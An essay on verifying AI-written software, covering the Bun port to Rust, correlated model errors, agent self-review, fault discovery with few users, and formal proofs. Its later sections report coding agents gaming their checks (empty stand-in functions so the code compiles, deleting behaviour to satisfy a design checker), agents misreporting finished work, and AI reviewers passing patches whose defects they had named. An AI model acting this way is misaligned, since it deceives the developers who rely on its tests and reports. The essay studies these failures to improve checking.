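The Zig line and its Rust translation both appear to add a file to a list and check the result. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always evaluates its argument. Rust's `debug_assert!` disappears from release builds along with everything inside it, so the released program never added the file. As a result, a feature that updates web pages during development stopped working in some projects, though it still worked in the debug builds that programmers use. Someone comparing the two lines could easily have approved the translation.

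Another regression came from a temporary number that Claude had left in place. It cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit. This also exposed an off-by-one error at the end of a list in the original Zig code, which Claude had copied. Few programs had reached the end of that list before.

A stricter check is to compare the compiled program with the original, byte for byte. Hobbyists who reconstruct the source code of old video games often do this, using the original compiler. If every byte matches, the two programs behave identically. A port to a new language can't pass this check, and new features have no original to compare with.

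### Do separately written programs fail together?

If a program has no existing version to compare it with, a developer could ask several models to write it independently and compare the results, a practice called N-version programming. Schleier-Smith (2025), an engineer at a company that sells reliability software, suggests in the talk *Vision* that AI could make this practical outside aerospace.

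Comparing versions of a program works best if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two versions fails on one input in a thousand. If their failures are unrelated, both will fail on one input in a million. If half of each version's failures are shared, both will fail on one in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. When both fail, a comparison will still reveal the problem if they give different wrong answers, but not if they give the same one.

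In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately by people fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each on a million random inputs. Most versions rarely failed, and six never did. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than expected if their failures were unrelated. People who work separately can still find the same parts of a problem difficult.

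Language models also share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared answers from more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. The questions were multiple-choice, so some agreement is due to chance, and a program can be wrong in many more ways. We therefore can't use the 60% figure to estimate how often two AI-written programs would produce the same wrong result.

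A similar concern applies to Anthropic's C compiler. Lattner thinks Claude effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust from its training data. If Claude had also copied a mistake from GCC, comparing the two compilers could never reveal it. The 11 faults Regehr found were of a different sort, so basic that he doesn't think fuzzers ever found one like them in GCC. YARPGen also computes the correct result itself, so it could have caught a copied mistake if one of its generated programs triggered it.

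### When the author checks its own work

Shared mistakes are probably most likely when a model checks its own code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) studied coding agents that build on their own earlier work. When that work had passed verification, they did nearly as well as when they built on human code. But when an agent failed to notice a mistake, everything it wrote afterwards depended on that mistake, and agents asked to review could "barely tell right from wrong". Telling the agent once that its work was wrong recovered part of the loss, while starting afresh without that information did not.

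*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) measured how well agents write checks to monitor their own programs. In four of five settings, the checks missed at least half of the failures. Codex's checks missed 52% in one video game and 89% in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Where a program could detect whether it had succeeded, a one-line rule about the outcome did better than the agent's checks. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) states in its subtitle that they don't.

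Sumner's experience with Bun was better. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They couldn't see the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and they were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case the new code passed a block of memory to another library, which would free it later, and then freed the block itself. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer noticed that the program would free the memory twice. These reviewers had an advantage over most because their job was to find differences from the Zig original, while an agent reviewing new code has to know what that code should do.

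*PROBE* (2026), a study of 20 open-source projects, showed that coding agents find different bugs from the ones maintainers fix. This is a reason to use both agents and human reviewers, who may notice problems the agents miss. However, maintainers may not consider some of the bugs agents find worth fixing.

### A hundred users instead of a million

Compilers also have far more users than most programs. If each of N users triggers a fault r times per day on average, and has a chance d of recognising it each time, the discovery rate is h = N r d per day and the average wait until somebody recognises the fault is 1/h days. The values used here for illustration, r = 0.00001 and d = 0.001, are invented.

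With a million users, h is 0.01 and the average wait is 100 days. With a hundred users, h is 0.000001 and the wait is a million days, or more than 2,700 years, although so few people also rarely run into the fault. The difference becomes clearer if a million people use 10,000 separate programs, each with 100 users and a fault of its own:

| | One program | 10,000 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Times a fault is triggered per day, at the start | 10 | 10 |
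| Average wait until somebody recognises any fault | 100 days | 100 days |
| People who benefit from the first fix | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Faults left after ten years | Almost certainly none | About 9,964 |
| Times a fault is triggered in ten years | About 1,000 | About 36,400 |

At first, both groups of users run into faults equally often, and someone in each group recognises one equally soon. But fixing the shared program removes the problem for everyone, while each fix to a small program removes only one ten-thousandth of the problem.

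For AI-written code, d could be far higher than 0.001. Someone who uses a small program to prepare invoices, for example, may know exactly what an invoice should contain and, unlike a programmer facing a compiler bug, has little besides the program to blame for a mistake. But even if people recognised the fault every time, the average wait with a hundred users would be 1,000 days, ten times as long as with a million users who almost never recognise it.

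Other factors might make d lower. A person who asks an agent to make a problem go away may never learn what caused it, just as programmers sometimes rearrange code until a compiler bug disappears. People who trust their program too much may also accept a wrong result without checking it.

The 10,000 faults may not be separate either. If one model made the same mistake in many programs, the first person to recognise it could warn the owners of the others, or ask an agent to search for it. Shared errors could therefore make repair easier, even though they weaken comparison between programs. But somebody would have to publish the mistake, and the owners of private programs would have to look for it.

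Willison (2026) confirmed that the Rust version of Bun was in production on millions of devices as part of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change. A mistake that affects one user in a million should surface much sooner in Bun than in a company's internal tool.

Fuzzing can also make up for some of the missing users. By July, a fuzzer had run Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, 100 billion times and led to around 15 proposed fixes. A fuzzer detects nearly every crash it causes, so d is close to 1 for crashes. To detect wrong answers, it needs a test oracle, and random inputs may also miss the situations in which real users trigger faults.

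Published repair records don't yet show that AI-written code is worse. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) estimates that 24.4% of later changes to code from the coding agent Devin were made to fix faults, compared with 23.6% for human code. The uncertainty is several points either way, so there may be no difference. These figures count only faults that somebody noticed. If people used or examined one kind of code less, its faults would be less likely to appear in them.

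### Output that changes from one run to the next

A compiler normally produces the same machine code each time it translates the same source with the same settings. This consistency lets developers use bisection to trace a failure to one change. It also let Airbus verify a pattern of instructions once and rely on it wherever the same symbol appeared. But a language model can write a different program each time it gets the same request.

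Once the program exists, this makes no difference to testing, because the source code stays the same until somebody changes it. It matters if people treat the request as the real source and have a model rewrite the program whenever the request changes, just as programmers recompile when they change their code. People who work this way can rerun their old tests, but years of successful use of the old program are little evidence that one the model has just written from scratch will work.

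Variation between runs also makes it harder to improve the model's instructions. *PRECEPT* (2026), which develops written security principles for coding agents, warns that revising them can have a smaller effect than an agent's variation from one run to the next. A developer who tries a new instruction once and gets safer code may have been lucky. A compiler developer can instead read the changed rule and perhaps prove it correct for every program.

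Sumner nevertheless got good results from something close to fixing the compiler. When Claude repeated a mistake, Sumner changed the instructions that all the copies of Claude followed instead of correcting each piece of code by hand. For example, when asked to make everything compile, Claude replaced some functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the stand-ins stopped appearing a few hours later.

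### Code fitted to its tests

Those empty functions let the program compile, which was all the check required, but they didn't do what Sumner wanted. A compiler can't game its tests like this, although its developers can. Coding agents do it often enough that testers have to allow for it, even if the agents aren't hostile.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gave agents the results of an automatic checker for broken design rules, such as limits on which parts of a program may use which others. The feedback improved every model's work. But in some repairs to Python programs, the agent met one of these limits by deleting the behaviour that broke it, when it should have moved that behaviour elsewhere, and the checker then had nothing to report. The checker's omissions also caused problems. In one case it listed only one of four faulty calls, and the smallest model treated the list as complete and left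 the other three.

Security tests have a similar weakness. *PRECEPT* notes that they can't distinguish secure code from code that no longer works, because a program that rejects every input also resists every attack. Testers therefore need to check that the program still works, as Paradigm does with its Solidity compiler.

The agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute, because agents sometimes misreport what they have done. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines this problem. A developer who reads only the final message could accept a program that the agent never finished.

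Fresh tests help, as Csmith and YARPGen did with the C compiler. But a test becomes less useful as a measure once an agent has used it to make repairs. Codex had fixed the failures that YARPGen found, so a clean YARPGen run partly reflected those fixes. The clean Csmith run was stronger evidence, because Codex had not been working on Csmith's failures.

### Can AI make the checking cheap enough?

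AI also reduces the work needed for tests, proofs and review, so developers could use checks they once reserved for aircraft or operating systems. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of the seL4 microkernel, a small operating-system core that had 8,700 lines of C in 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines for every line of the program. For most software it was cheaper to live with the bugs, especially as much of the harm fell on users. Kleppmann expects AI to change this, and Claude's proofs about 123 libraries suggest that the change has begun.

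Even when proofs are easy to produce, they have to prove the right theorem. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a set of 300 programming problems with formal specifications. One of the researchers reviewed them all, and the review and later proofs turned up errors in 22. Fourteen specifications were wrong, and for nine of these the researchers already had a computer-checked proof of the wrong statement. Those proofs were valid, so no proof checker could have caught the mistakes. Somebody had to read the specification and compare it with the description of the problem, but a specification can be much shorter than the program and its proof.

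The proof also has to be about the program that people run. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns of a "semantic gap" between real software and the version of it in a proof assistant. A reader replied that developers can avoid most of this gap by writing the software in Lean. The remaining gap would be Lean's compiler, which can have bugs like any other.

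Cheaper review by AI models has had mixed results. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked plausible but were wrong. In 163 reviews, the model named a specific concern about how the patch worked and passed it anyway. In another 106, it raised no concern. At one setting, Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches, and it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have treated the missing behaviour as something the task didn't require, in which case the cause was again an unclear specification. A person who read the comments as well as the verdict could have caught some of these patches without examining the code.

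Some checks need neither a specification nor a reviewer, because the programming language enforces them. In *Local Reasoning for Global Properties*, Tratt (2026) finds that AI often writes good individual functions but struggles when the code depends on the whole program. One such problem is the data race, in which two threads use the same memory without coordination and at least one of them changes it. Rust's compiler rejects ordinary code that could cause a data race, so checking each function helps guarantee that the whole program has none. Tratt took under five minutes to make a single-threaded website builder use several threads, and it worked the first time.

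Sumner chose Rust for similar reasons. Many of the old Bun's crashes came from using memory after freeing it, and Rust's compiler turns most such mistakes into errors that an agent has to fix before the program will run. About 4% of the new Bun's code is in `unsafe` blocks, where the programmer takes over some of these checks. The rest relies on the Rust compiler's checks, but for seven years the compiler accepted a five-line program that used freed memory.
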